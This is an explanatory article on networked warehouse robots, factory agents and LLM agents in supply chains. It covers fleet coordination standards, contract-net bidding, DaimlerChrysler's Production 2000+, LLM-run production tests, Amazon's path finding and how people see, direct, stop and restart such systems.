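# Networked robots and AI agents in supply chains and factories, and how people keep control of them

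## What networked robots and software agents are, and what controlling them means

Networked robots are machines that exchange messages with other machines, and with computers elsewhere, to do their work. Warehouses use them to carry shelves and boxes, and factories use them to move parts between workstations. Firms also run programs that forecast sales, plan production and order from suppliers. An *agent* here is a machine or program that observes its situation and chooses actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. Manufacturing researchers have long used the word in roughly this sense. *Cooperative Control in Production and Logistics* (Monostori, Valckenaers and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent as a self-directed entity that can communicate with other agents and decides mainly on local, usually partial, information. An *LLM agent* is an agent whose decisions come from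 a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots.

A *fleet* is a group of robots or vehicles that one operator runs, usually through a *central coordinator*, which is software that assigns tasks or routes to all of them. A *swarm* has no such coordinator. *Signaling and Social Learning in Swarms of Robots* (2024) defines swarm robotics by decentralised coordination toward a common goal, with each robot able to sense and act only in its immediate surroundings. A thousand carts under one planning program are therefore a fleet, although people often call any large group of robots a swarm.

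### One order, from the click to the factory and back

When a customer orders a cordless drill, the web shop's software checks the stock, picks a warehouse and gives a delivery date. In the warehouse, the central coordinator chooses which cart fetches the drill and usually which route it takes.

The cart's own controller has less to decide, and a cart on a fixed line is barely an agent by the definition above. The German car industry's association, VDA, and the machine builders' association, VDMA, publish a common interface between coordinator and robot. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), known as VDA 5050, has the fleet's software assign orders, set routes for robots that follow fixed lines, clear deadlocks, schedule battery charging and communicate with doors and lifts. The robot works out where it is, drives, picks up and sets down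 loads, and reports its state. A freely navigating robot also plans its own path, unless the coordinator sends one.

The drill leaves the shelf and the stock falls to 40, the level at which the firm's planning program reorders. A purchasing program sends the drill maker an order for 200. A person may approve the order, or the firm may require approval only above a certain sum. That threshold is a *guardrail*, a fixed limit that the firm enforces outside the agent. At the drill maker, another planning program turns the order into production jobs, finds too few motors in stock and orders more. The motor supplier's program accepts the order or offers a later date. A scheduling program on the factory floor assigns the jobs to machines, and carts bring the parts. Trucks take the finished drills back to the warehouse, where the coordinator again chooses a cart.

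No single person or program makes all the decisions in this chain. The web shop's planner has no data on the motor supplier's stock, and the motor supplier doesn't know who the customer is. Only orders, promised dates and confirmations pass between them. Most of these programs don't need a language model. For example, a reorder level can be calculated with one line of arithmetic.

### What the cloud adds, and what it costs

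*A Survey of Research on Cloud Robotics and Automation* (2015) uses the term *cloud robotics* for any robot or automation system that relies on data or code from a network to support its operation. The robots can use shared libraries of maps and images, and computing power on demand. They can also share control policies (learned rules for what to do in which situation), so that one robot's practice benefits the others. People can remotely help a robot identify an object or recover from an error. The operator can update all the robots from one place, so a new map reaches every robot the same night, even if the map is faulty.

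Relying on the cloud adds delay and makes a robot dependent on its network connection. Most cloud servers sit several network links away from the robot, which *Edge Computing and its Application in Robotics* (2025) treats as a key drawback for time-sensitive work. In *Network Offloading Policies for Cloud Robotics*, Chinchali, Sharma and colleagues (2019) noted that data sent over congested wireless links can arrive late or never. They trained a policy that decided when the robot should query the cloud, and it improved performance on vision tasks to between 1.3 and 2.6 times that of the benchmark strategies.

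A server inside the building shortens the distance data has to travel. In *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026) studied models that take camera images and a written instruction and return the robot's next 10 to 50 movements. A strong graphics processor on a local server returned movements up to about three times faster than a chip on the robot, even with the Wi-Fi delay included. A late response can make an arm jerk or halt an assembly line. In their largest experiment, one server with four processors ran eight models for up to 64 robots and met 98% of the deadlines. If all 64 robots requested movements twice a second, the missed 2% would still mean two or three late responses each second. A fault in that server would also affect every robot.

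Another design divides the work by speed. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026), a large model in the cloud does the slow planning while a small controller on the robot combines the current camera picture with the latest plan it has received. The robot doesn't wait for a new plan, so it sometimes acts on an old one.

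### Ten carts, two lifts, and one lift breaks

For example, a small warehouse might have two floors, two lifts and ten carts. Each cart needs a lift once every ten minutes, and each trip occupies a lift for a minute and a half. The carts therefore need 15 minutes of lift time in every ten-minute period, and the two lifts supply 20. If one lift breaks, the other supplies only ten, so at most six or seven of every ten trips can take place, however the carts are coordinated. Coordination still determines which loads wait, where the carts stand while they wait, and how bad the next fault will be.

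Under central coordination, the coordinator receives the lift's fault signal, sends the urgent loads to the working lift first and parks the spare carts where they block nobody. It can do this because it has data on all ten carts. According to *Task Allocation in Mobile Robot Fleets* (2025), robots that choose for themselves mostly find only local optima because they lack data about distant robots. But central coordination works only while the coordinator is running and within reach of every robot (*Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms*, 2025). If the power cut that stopped the lift also stopped the coordinator, all ten carts would soon stand still, including those that didn't need a lift.

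In a hierarchy, each zone controller manages one lift and five of the carts, and a higher controller manages both zones. When lift A breaks, its zone controller holds back its five carts at once, but it cannot send them to lift B, which is in the other zone. The request has to go through the higher controller, and zone B's controller then has ten carts and a plan for five. The hierarchy does limit network traffic. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) uses fixed groups for this reason. Robots plan jointly within a group, and the groups exchange messages.

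Decentralised carts each choose their own lift. A cart that finds lift A out of service alerts the carts in radio range and turns toward lift B. No other system needs to be running. But within minutes all ten carts have chosen lift B, their queue traps the cart inside it, and neither lift moves anything. A rule to keep the doorway clear would prevent this, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand. *Omni-scale Learning-based Sequential Decision Framework for Order Fulfillment of Tote-handling Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that independently trained policies and fixed rules perform worse in dense fleets.

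Most real warehouses mix the methods. According to *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a central system typically assigns the tasks while the robots navigate and avoid each other locally. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) proposes making swarming a capability that a robot system can use when conditions call for it, instead of a type of system that engineers must choose at the start.

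*When Does Hierarchy Help?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares such schemes in a simulated factory with five areas and twelve work cells. LLM agents scheduled jobs under energy budgets, with machine breakdowns and transport times to account for. The researchers changed only who could decide what. They tested a central scheme, a hierarchical scheme, a bidding scheme in which cells compete for work through a mediator, and a "holonic" scheme, which is a hierarchy whose cells may refuse work and whose areas may reroute it. The table gives averages for one model, GPT-5.4, on one software framework, LangGraph.

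| Scheme | Jobs finished, of 10 | Simulated time at the end | Messages | Breaches of limits | Runs cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 9.8 | 78.2 | 118 | 32.4 | 3% |
| Hierarchical | 9.2 | 66.5 | 115 | 57.2 | 13% |
| Bidding | 10.0 | 64.4 | 471 | 57.7 | 0% |
| Holonic | 2.8 | 25.9 | 90 | 5.3 | 93% |

The bidding scheme finished every job, and did so sooner than the central scheme, but it used four times as many messages. The holonic scheme stayed within its limits mainly because it did so little, and its times were short because some runs ended early in deadlock or without progress. With another model, Gemini-3-Flash, the holonic scheme finished 9.0 jobs, which fits poorly with the paper's general finding that the coordination scheme matters more than the model.

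The good results for central coordination also need careful interpretation, because the simulation includes machine breakdowns and repairs but not the loss of the coordinator or the network, which is the most serious fault for a central system. And since bidding ran through a mediator, the experiment provides little evidence about true swarms.

### Seeing, directing, stopping and restarting

People have control of a group of machines when they can see what it does, direct it, stop it and restart it. The rules in VDA 5050 show what each of these abilities requires in practice and what its limits are, although VDA 5050 does not divide control this way.

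*Seeing* starts with the state message, which the robot sends whenever something relevant changes and at least every 30 seconds. If the connection breaks, the server that relays the messages sends out a notice. The interface's documentation rightly advises against using this notice to check the robot's health, because a cart that has lost its connection may be in serious trouble or may only have a steel rack blocking its signal. State messages from individual robots also don't show how well the group is working. Ten carts can each report that they are waiting for a lift and have no fault, while nothing moves. The supervisor therefore also needs figures for the whole group, such as queue length or loads delivered per hour.

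*Directing* a cart means sending it a route in two parts. The cart may drive the first part, the "base", but must stop at its end unless the coordinator releases more. The second part, the "horizon", is only a plan, which the coordinator can change freely. The coordinator can never change the base, because a correction sent over an unreliable radio link might not arrive in time. A longer base makes driving smoother but gives the coordinator less control over the cart.

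For *stopping*, every robot must accept commands to pause and to cancel an order. A pause ends automatic driving, but the robot continues any action it cannot pause. After a cancellation, a line-guided robot may continue to the next feasible point on its route. VDA calls cancelling unreliable, again because of the radio link, and a cart that has lost its connection drives on to the end of its base. The control room therefore cannot rely on a stop command to halt a cart immediately. VDA states that the interface is not a safety standard, so people in the aisle need separate protection. Stopping can also do damage, as when a cart halts halfway into lift B and puts the second lift out of action too. For some machines, standing still is not what engineers call a *safe state*, a condition in which people can leave a machine without it causing harm.

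Restarting a robot is easy after a pause, since it still holds its order and continues. Once a person has taken over in manual mode, the order is gone. After a shutdown command, the interface cannot start the robot again because the connection no longer exists. A robot that has lost track of its position needs a person's help. The sequence in which the ten carts restart also matters, because if they all resume at once with the orders they held before the fault, they all drive to the same lift.

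The four abilities also apply to purchasing agents, though stopping an agent does not cancel the orders it has already placed. A firm can switch its agent off in a second, but the order for 200 drills still stands, and the supplier may already have cut the metal.

### Why control of each agent is not enough

Even if every cart and program has passed its tests and obeys every command, the group can still go wrong, partly because each one works from incomplete data and partly because the data are old. A cart moving at two metres a second travels a metre during a half-second delay. In purchasing, delays run to days or weeks, so an order placed today is based on last week's sales and arrives next month.

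Part of a network can fail while the rest keeps running as if nothing had happened, whereas a program on a single computer usually stops as a whole when it crashes. For example, a warehouse lift may break down while the web shop still offers next-day delivery of goods from the upper floor. Or a supplier's confirmation may get lost, so the buyer's program sends the order again and two deliveries arrive. VDA 5050 guards against similar errors with robots by numbering every update to an order, so that a robot ignores exact repeats and rejects outdated updates. Firms that trade with each other need to agree on a similar rule, which a single agent cannot establish alone.

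The least intuitive problems arise when rules that work well separately are combined. As Monostori and colleagues note, control engineers have long known that connecting stable systems can produce an unstable one. In an invented example, a factory's purchasing agent orders 1.2 extra motors for every motor it expects to be missing, as a modest safety margin. The supplier's agent responds to larger orders by spreading its deliveries over a longer period, so each extra motor ordered leaves the factory short by 0.9 motors. A shortage of 100 motors leads to 120 extra orders, which lead to a shortage of 108. Each round multiplies the shortage by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so it roughly doubles after nine rounds.

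If the factory had ordered exactly what was missing, the factor would have been 0.9 and the gap would have shrunk to 39 in the same time. This is the idea behind small-gain theorems in control theory. In the simplest case, a loop settles down if the product of the reactions around it stays below one. A related problem in supply chains is the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from the shop back to the factory. Inspecting either agent alone would not reveal the fault in the loop, because the fault lies in the product of their reactions. Either firm could fix it by reacting less, but neither could tell from its own data that it should.

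### What runs at scale at the end of 2026

Centrally directed robot fleets are in ordinary use. *Facultative Swarming* describes warehouse systems that use a central planner to route hundreds of mobile robots, and Amazon's is the best-known such fleet. Fleets that mix robots from several makers are common enough that the industry maintains a shared interface for them. VDA (2026) announced version 3.0 of the interface in April, the first to account for the main characteristics of freely navigating robots. Planning software and automatic reordering are older than these fleets.

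Factories whose robots get their movements from AI models on a shared server are at an earlier stage. Adamopoulos and colleagues name BMW, Amazon and DHL as companies that are introducing robotic fleets. They expect highly automated "robot AI factories" to spread, but their own 64 robots were part of an experiment. The LLM agents that Wang and colleagues tested scheduled work in a simulated factory. Supply chains in which many firms' agents plan, buy and produce without human involvement are still a forecast.

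Swarms in the strict sense have stayed in the laboratory longest. In the swarm robotics chapter of *Roadmap for Animate Matter* (2024), Andreagiovanni Reina found no commercial applications. Some may have appeared since, but one obstacle remains. Industrial certification requires formal proof of how a system will behave, which *Facultative Swarming* (October 2026) lists among the things that pure swarms give up.

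## Factories in which machines bid for work

A conventional production schedule assigns each job to a machine in advance. When a machine breaks down, somebody has to make a new schedule while parts pile up. In a factory that runs on bidding, machines bid for each job only once the part is ready for it. A car maker in Stuttgart ran one production line this way for years with good results, but did not build a second.

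### The contract net protocol

The usual form of bidding goes back to *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980), which demonstrated it on sensor networks rather than in factories. Computers that have tasks negotiate with computers that may be able to carry them out. In a factory, one software agent acts for each part and another for each machine. The part's agent *announces* the job, and the agent of each machine that can do it answers with a *bid*, such as the time the machine would need to finish. The part's agent compares the bids and *awards* the job. When the work is done, the machine's agent *reports* the result. In the *ContractNetInitiator* component of JADE, an open-source toolkit for building agents, this report contains either the result or a notice of failure.

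Suppose three machines can drill a cylinder head, the part that closes off the top of an engine's cylinders. Each machine bids the number of minutes until it would finish, which is the time to clear its queue plus the time to drill the part.

| Machine | Minutes per part | Parts ahead | First bid | Bid for the other stranded part | Second bid for our part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 18 | 14 | 14 |
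| B | 5 | 2 | 15 | broken | broken |
| C | 8 | 1 | 16 | 12 | 20 |

Machine B wins with a bid of 15 minutes. Four minutes later it breaks down with one part clamped inside and two waiting, ours second in line. B's agent reports the failure, and the agents of the two waiting parts announce their jobs again. The agent of the part ahead of ours goes first and chooses C, which now needs 12 minutes. That lengthens C's queue, so the best bid for our part comes from A, which finishes it at minute 18. The breakdown delays our part by three minutes, and nobody has to redo the schedule.

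This recovery depends on an accurate report from B. If B's controller fails along with its drill, B sends no message, so the part's agent also needs a deadline after which it treats a missing message as a failure. A machine that reports success without drilling is harder to handle because none of the four steps checks its report.

### How bidding fails

The two auctions after the breakdown went well because they ran one after the other. If they had run at the same time, C would have bid 12 minutes for both parts, both would have gone to C, and one would have finished at minute 24.

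Even an undisturbed auction can produce a poor schedule if the bids ignore parts that have yet to arrive. Suppose machine A drills a part in four minutes and machine B in five. Part X can go to either, and its agent picks A. A moment later part Y arrives, which only A can drill. Y waits four minutes for X and is finished after eight. If X had gone to B, both parts would have been finished after five. A could have prevented this by making a less attractive bid for X, but only with a forecast of arriving parts, which is the kind of data a central planner has.

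Each auction selects the best bid for a single part, without regard to the factory's total output. Monostori and colleagues list short-sighted decisions, chaotic behaviour and difficulty of analysis among the drawbacks of cooperative control. In *Wasp-like Agents for Distributed Factory Coordination*, Cicirello and Smith (2001) called it an open challenge to find local rules that make the whole factory efficient. They adapted rules from the way wasps divide the work of a nest to decide which jobs each machine should accept. The machines settled on a division of work that gave the best overall performance and changed it when demand changed, but Cicirello and Smith showed this only for simple factories.

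The worst failure is deadlock, which can happen when two machines are full and each holds a finished part that only the other can work on next. Neither can accept a part until it releases one, so both stop, and eventually the line behind them stops too.

### Production 2000+

In the late 1990s an industrial consortium led by DaimlerChrysler developed Production 2000+, a factory line that runs on auctions. *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control* (Bussmann and Schild, 2000) described the line's design and proved some of its properties.

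The engineers first had to build a line that gave the agents choices, so they provided more than one suitable machine for every operation. Three conveyors ran alongside the machines, one leading into each machine, one going past it and one running back. Parts could circle on the conveyors while they waited for a busy machine. Each part, machine and conveyor switch had its own agent.

When a part enters the line or leaves a machine, its agent sends out a list of the operations still to be done. A machine's bid contains two numbers: how many parts it already has, and how many of the listed operations it could do in a row. Unlike the bids in the example above, these contain no times. The part goes to the machine with the fewest parts, and the number of operations only breaks ties. A machine that is briefly out of order also bids, since it may be running again by the time the part arrives. The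 auction needs no protection against dishonest bids because one company designed all the agents, which firms that buy from each other can't assume.

Each machine counts the parts waiting for it and the parts it has finished that don't yet have a next machine. When the total reaches a fixed limit, the machine stops bidding. If the limit is four and the machines at the next stage break down, finished parts collect until the machine's count reaches four. The machines that feed it then have nowhere to send their own finished parts, so their counts rise too. The backlog spreads back to the loader, which puts fewer new parts on the line. This keeps the conveyors from filling up, because a jam can go on reducing output long after technicians have repaired the original fault.

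A strict limit would allow the deadlock described above wherever parts can also travel backwards, for example for repairs. Bussmann and Schild therefore let full machines bid too, but with a warning attached. A part may accept such a bid and enter the full machine only if no machine further along the line has bid and every other bid also carries a warning. If two machines are full, a part from the first can move to the second. The second is then one part over its limit and the first is one part under, so the first can take a part in exchange and the total number of parts stays the same.

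This provably prevents deadlock, which requires a ring of machines in which each waits for the next. Because a part can force a backward move, such a ring could contain only forward moves, and those never lead back to where they started. Bussmann and Schild also proved that the total number of parts stays within the sum of the machines' limits, as long as each loop in the flow of parts has only one point of entry. Rules that each agent applies locally rarely provide such guarantees about the whole line.

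They could not prove that every part eventually gets a machine, because a part can lose every auction. They suggested either giving the parts budgets, from which the winner compensates the losers, or keeping a waiting list at each machine. Budgets would need a central board showing all the bids, so waiting lists suit a decentralised line better.

In a simulated run of 63 hours with 36 machines, using real cycle times and breakdown patterns, the line using the auction made 70.54 parts an hour, 99.7% of the theoretical optimum of 70.73. Existing lines at the time reached at most 75% of their theoretical output. This suggests a gain of about a third, but the new line also had duplicate machines and extra conveyors. Bussmann and Schild did not compare the auction with a central scheduler on the same equipment, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the bidding. They also tried a mix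 of products in which every item was different. Output was satisfactory, but the optimum was too complex to calculate.

In 1999 DaimlerChrysler installed a real line in its Stuttgart-Untertürkheim plant as a bypass to an existing line for cylinder heads, which meant the old line could carry on if the new one failed. According to Bussmann and Schild, performance tests confirmed the simulations, though their paper gives no hourly figures from the factory. The company later moved the line to another site, added two machines and ran it for five years, until production of that cylinder head ended.

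DaimlerChrysler decided against building a second line for commercial reasons. The line's main advantage was that it could switch to almost any product, but the company would have had to pay for this flexibility upfront and might never have needed it. In practice, a line rarely makes more than two or three main variants at a time. Gantry loaders, which lift parts from machine to machine on an overhead frame, raised productivity by a similar amount for less money.

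### PROSA, a compromise between central and local control

Some designers wanted a system that reacts as quickly as bidding but plans further ahead. The best-known result is PROSA, which Hendrik Van Brussel and colleagues published in 1998. Monostori and colleagues note that it was designed especially for production and logistics. The name stands for the product, resource, order and staff agents that make up the system. A product agent holds the instructions for making something, a resource agent runs a machine, an order agent manages one job as it moves through the factory, and staff agents give advice.

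PROSA is a *holonic* design. A holon is a unit that runs itself but also belongs to a larger unit, as a workstation belongs to a production area. The staff agents make the design a compromise, because one of them can hold data on the whole factory and calculate a central schedule, but the other agents may depart from it. In the example with parts X and Y, a staff agent with both orders on its list would advise X's order agent to use the slower machine B. If B had just broken down, the order agent would ignore the advice and send X to A.

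The factory then needs a rule for when agents should disregard advice. Agents that follow it too long act on an outdated schedule, but dropping it too readily makes them short-sighted again. The holonic scheme that Wang and colleagues tested did well with one language model and badly with another, which is some reason for caution.

Newer proposals also keep some central control. Avhad, Schou and Madsen (2023), in *A framework for multi-robot control in execution of a Swarm Production System*, outline a concept for a factory in which even the workstations are mobile robots. The robots can bid for tasks, but it would be a fleet rather than a swarm by the definitions used here, because a program called the Swarm Manager plans and schedules the work.

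### Why so few factories adopted it

One much-repeated explanation comes from Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Helicase*, a paper about LLM agents that research supply chains on the web. They credit an earlier review with finding four barriers to the use of agents in industry:

- Designing and debugging custom agents is expensive.
- The systems don't scale beyond toy examples.
- Coordination between agents breaks down easily.
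- Agents that follow hand-written rules can't cope with anything the rules leave out.

*Will bots take over the supply chain?* (Xu, Mak and Brintrup, 2021) reviews 132 papers on agents in supply chains. Its summary lists immature technology, poor fit with firms' existing information systems and lack of trust in AI as obstacles to adoption. It also repeats six reasons that Vladimír Mařík and Duncan McFarlane gave in 2005, including higher cost than central solutions, a lack of common standards and engineers' preference for central control.

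Long and colleagues argue that LLM agents directly address the four barriers they list, because such agents start with broad general knowledge, communicate in ordinary language and need no specialist programming. Even if that is right, the difference between the lists matters, because a more capable agent doesn't by itself solve the problems of trust, standards and existing software. Xu and colleagues also found no research on error handling in these systems. That alone would be a good reason for a factory manager to wait, because one agent's failure should not be allowed to spread to others.

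DaimlerChrysler stopped because the benefit didn't justify the cost, a reason that is also missing from the lists. *The impact of multiagent systems on autonomous production* also started from the problem of unclear benefits, and used questions to 18 industry experts to clarify them. The experts identified 11 uses for such systems, with possible benefits and barriers. The agents that did reach companies often came as part of ordinary planning software, where a firm can add them without rebuilding its factory. Xu and colleagues give the example of SAP, whose prototype agent estimated the risk of running out of stock and triggered a new order when the risk passed a threshold. Procter & Gamble used agents in its planning through its SAP system.

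### Production lines run by LLM agents

Laboratory production lines offer some evidence on whether language models remove the barriers. *Incorporating Large Language Models into Production Systems for Enhanced Task Automation* (2024) describes a physical production system at the University of Stuttgart. Its agents work in a hierarchy and do not bid for tasks. A manager agent turns an event into a list of subtasks, and operator agents break these into single machine operations.

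*A Large Language Model-based multi-agent manufacturing system for intelligent shopfloor* (2024) describes a test in a laboratory in Wuxi, China, with lathes, milling machines, engraving machines, transport vehicles and robot arms. The agents negotiate in ordinary language over which machine gets a job, so the system closely resembles the contract net. For a series of random orders based on past production, the paper reports a shorter total completion time than with any of the methods it was compared with. The language models took over only the allocation of work. The laboratory already had software agents that could operate every machine, so the costly job of connecting the machines had been done before the test.

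*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed test, a simulation of a small demonstration line where six stations around a conveyor put wooden blocks on a plate, inspect the result and deliver it. The researchers, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, compared three arrangements: one agent that ran everything, a central agent that directed six station agents, and six station agents that messaged each other as equals. They tested each arrangement ten times on each of nine tasks, using the same freely available model, Gemma 4, throughout.

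Overall, the single agent and the six agents working as equals each completed 93% of the runs, and the central agent with its helpers completed 87%. The five simplest tasks raised all three averages, because every arrangement solved them every time. The last three tasks contained faults that triggered no alarm.

| Hidden fault | One agent | Central agent with helpers | Six equals |
|---|---|---|---|
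| One station has only defective blocks | 100% | 20% | 90% |
| A station reports placing blocks but places none | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| The conveyor reports moving the plate but doesn't | 40% | 100% | 50% |

On these three tasks, the single agent and the equals each averaged 80%, and the central agent averaged 63%. No arrangement was best at everything. The central agent concentrated on transport and always found a way round the broken conveyor. But when the blocks were defective, it usually kept sending the plate back and forth between assembly and inspection until time ran out. Even its two successful runs needed more than 250 operations, each of which would have moved a machine on a real line. Had the agent known of the defect, 18 operations would have been enough.

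The results most clearly support the claim about hand-written rules. The agents often worked out the cause of these faults and used another station or route, although nobody had programmed them to recognise the faults. A basic contract net fails when a machine falsely reports success, but here the agents checked the report against the inspection station's findings.

The claim about cost is weaker. Köhle and colleagues still had to write instructions for the agents covering the stations, their blocks and the order of the steps. A separate program withheld any operation that was physically impossible at that moment, which is a guardrail in the sense used here. Another program gave each agent current information about the factory before every decision. Without that information, the single agent's success rate on the conveyor fault fell from 40% to 20%. The information came from the simulation,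 whereas a real factory would need sensors, which make errors. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) also stresses that a language model needs modular interfaces to read data from the machines and control them, and somebody has to build those interfaces.

The six equal agents failed on the conveyor fault half the time because one agent's findings became diluted as they passed to the others. Overall, the six did no better than one agent working alone and took about twice as long. Six stations are also far fewer than the 36 machines in DaimlerChrysler's simulation a quarter of a century earlier, and Köhle and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work in a larger factory.

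The older system's clearest advantage is that it is easier to trust. Bussmann and Schild could prove that their line would never deadlock. The evidence for the LLM agents consists only of success rates from ten runs per task, and in a factory that makes 70 parts an hour, even a 2% failure rate would mean more than one failure an hour on average. Köhle and colleagues suggest another use for the agents that would avoid much of this problem. The agents would write a production program and run it in simulation, and an engineer would approve it before any real machine moved. With a fixed program, however, the line could no longer adapt if a conveyor failed in the middle of a shift.

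### Humanoid robots

Production 2000+ got its flexibility from duplicate machines and extra conveyors. Makers of humanoid robots promise flexibility from robots that can move to whatever job needs doing. Most of the evidence so far is about single robots doing single tasks.

At Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, a wheeled robot with a torso and arms, made by the British company Humanoid, moved containers. The two companies reported 60 moves an hour and a success rate above 90%. At a 90% success rate, one robot would fail six times an hour, which one person could easily handle, but 20 robots would fail twice a minute. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, robots from the American company Figure loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure reported that they loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. This record is longer than the one from Erlangen,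 but both cover a single repeated task.

Humanoid has presented KinetIQ, software for running whole fleets of robots. The company says a top layer assigns work to the robots and lower layers control what each one does, so coordination is again central. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech has gone further in getting robots to work together. In 2025 it announced that a group of its humanoids had trained in a Zeekr car factory in Ningbo, where they sorted parts and carried loads jointly. UBTech calls this swarm intelligence, although it says a shared AI model plans for the group.

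All these figures and descriptions come from companies that make or use the robots, not from independent measurement. They also don't include how much a group of machines still produces after one breaks down, which is what made the Stuttgart line interesting.

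## Amazon's warehouse robots and other centrally directed fleets

The largest robot fleets today consist of much simpler machines than humanoids. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, whose wheeled robots carry whole shelves to workers so that they don't have to walk the aisles. Amazon now operates more robots than any other organisation, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). A central coordinator assigns each shelf carrier its task, instead of having the robots bid for work, and the hard part is getting them all across a crowded floor.

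### The floor as a graph

*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, describes a warehouse floor as a *graph*, a set of locations and the permitted moves between them. Each move has a direction, so a graph can include one-way aisles. A robot's state at any moment is its location, its heading, its goal and whether it is carrying a load. The robot can drive forward one or more locations, turn, load, unload or wait. Every task from the coordinator is to pick up an object at one location and put it down at another.

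Amazon's robots work on two main kinds of floor. On storage floors, they drive under shelving units called pods, lift them and take them to workstations. Pods fill much of the space, which leaves the robots little room to move. On sortation floors, each robot carries one package to the chute for its destination, and congestion builds when many packages need the same chute at once.

### Finding routes that don't collide

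Planning a route for one robot on such a graph is easy, but it is hard to plan routes for all the robots at once so that none collide and the trips take as little time as possible. Computer scientists call this harder problem *multi-agent path finding*.

In a simple example, a corridor of four cells is closed at both ends and has a bay beside cell 2 with room for one robot. Robot Red has to get from cell 1 to cell 4, and robot Blue from cell 4 to cell 1. In each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Alone, each would need three steps, or six in total. But if both start at once, after one step Red is in cell 2 and Blue is in cell 3, and each has to move into the other's cell. *A Conflict-Based Search Framework for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2021) calls this swap an *edge conflict*. A *vertex conflict* occurs when two robots would be in the same cell at the same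 time.

*Conflict-based search* is a method that finds the best set of routes. *Where Paths Collide* (2025), a survey of the field, sets out its steps:

1. Plan the quickest route for each robot as if the others weren't there.
2. Look for the first conflict. If there is none, the plan is finished.
3. Otherwise make two copies of the plan. In one copy, forbid the first robot to make the conflicting move at that moment. In the other, forbid the second robot to make it.
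4. In each copy, find a new quickest route for the robot with the new restriction.
5. Take the cheapest plan made so far that has not yet been split, and go back to step 2.

In one copy of the corridor plan, Red may not drive from cell 2 to cell 3 in the second step. Red's quickest alternative is to wait once, but then both robots end up in cell 2, so the search has to split that plan again. In the other copy, Blue waits and the robots meet in cell 3. Both plans take seven steps and fail. The shortest plan that works takes eight, because Red has to pull into the bay.

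| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red's cell | 1 | 2 | bay | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Blue's cell | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The search always continues with the shortest plan, so the first plan without a conflict is also the best. Splitting cannot rule out the best plan. *Conflict-Based Search for Connected Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2020) explains that every valid plan obeys at least one of the two prohibitions, because two robots can never both make the conflicting move.

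Providing this guarantee can take a lot of computing time. Even for two robots in four cells, the search has to make at least seven plans before it can accept one. Each conflict splits a plan in two, so 20 conflicts that each force a choice can lead to about a million combinations. On a working floor, new tasks also arrive while the program is still searching. Huang, Dilkina and Koenig (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Conflicts for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Conflict-Based Search*, trained a program to choose which conflict to resolve first. This made the search significantly faster, but each conflict still split the problem in two. The first version of *DeepFleet* says that conflict-based search offers strong guarantees but struggles to scale in dense, real-time environments.

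A faster approach is to plan the robots' routes one at a time, with each new route avoiding those already fixed. In the corridor, this works if the planner starts with Blue, because Red can then use the bay. If it plans Red's route first and picks the quickest one, Blue has no way past, and the planner finds no solution even though one exists. According to the revised version of *DeepFleet*, even the fast methods struggle to scale once they must account for the dynamics and physical limits of real robots.

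### Congestion and deadlock

Robots on collision-free routes can still delay each other. *Congestion-aware policy synthesis for multirobot systems* says congestion occurs when robots in the same area have to manoeuvre around each other, which lengthens their trips. Longer trips can then make the congestion worse. Suppose a coordinator starts ten trips a minute and each takes four minutes, so 40 robots are moving at any time. If congestion lengthens the trips to five minutes and the coordinator keeps starting ten a minute, 50 robots will be moving at any time, and the extra ten will slow the others down further. The coordinator can break this loop by starting fewer trips, much as DaimlerChrysler's line took on fewer new parts when machines broke down.

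Deadlock is harder to clear. A simple way to prevent collisions is to make robots reserve a location before entering it, as the simulations in *DeepFleet* do. But if Red is in cell 2 and Blue is in cell 3, and each needs the other's cell, both wait. The coordinator has to notice this and back one of them into a free space, which a crowded floor may not have. If the software fails, a person has to help, and a few people can help only a few robots at a time. Waymo had this problem with its robotaxis during a blackout in San Francisco.

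### What DeepFleet predicts

Avoiding a jam is easier than clearing one, but it requires a forecast. DeepFleet makes forecasts by learning from records of how real robots moved. Amazon chose this over simulating the floor, even though it knows exactly what software its robots run, because simulating a couple of thousand robots accurately and faster than real time would take too much computing power. Improving the fleet's plans already uses all the available computing time. DeepFleet has four models, which differ mainly in the information they use.

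- The *robot-centric* model predicts each robot's next action from the robot's recent history and its surroundings: the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest floor locations and the 100 nearest objects, such as pods or chutes.
- The *robot-floor* model also predicts actions robot by robot, but combines each robot's history with a snapshot of the whole floor.
- The *image-floor* model treats the floor as a picture in which each location is one pixel. It predicts the next picture from the past 60 seconds, much as a program might continue a video.
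- The *graph-floor* model works on the graph of locations, with a copy of each location for each moment. It passes information between neighbouring locations in repeated rounds, and a further mechanism links distant ones.

The researchers tested the models on seven days of data from seven floors that they had kept out of training. Each model predicted the next 60 seconds step by step, using each prediction as input for the next, so early errors carried over into later steps.

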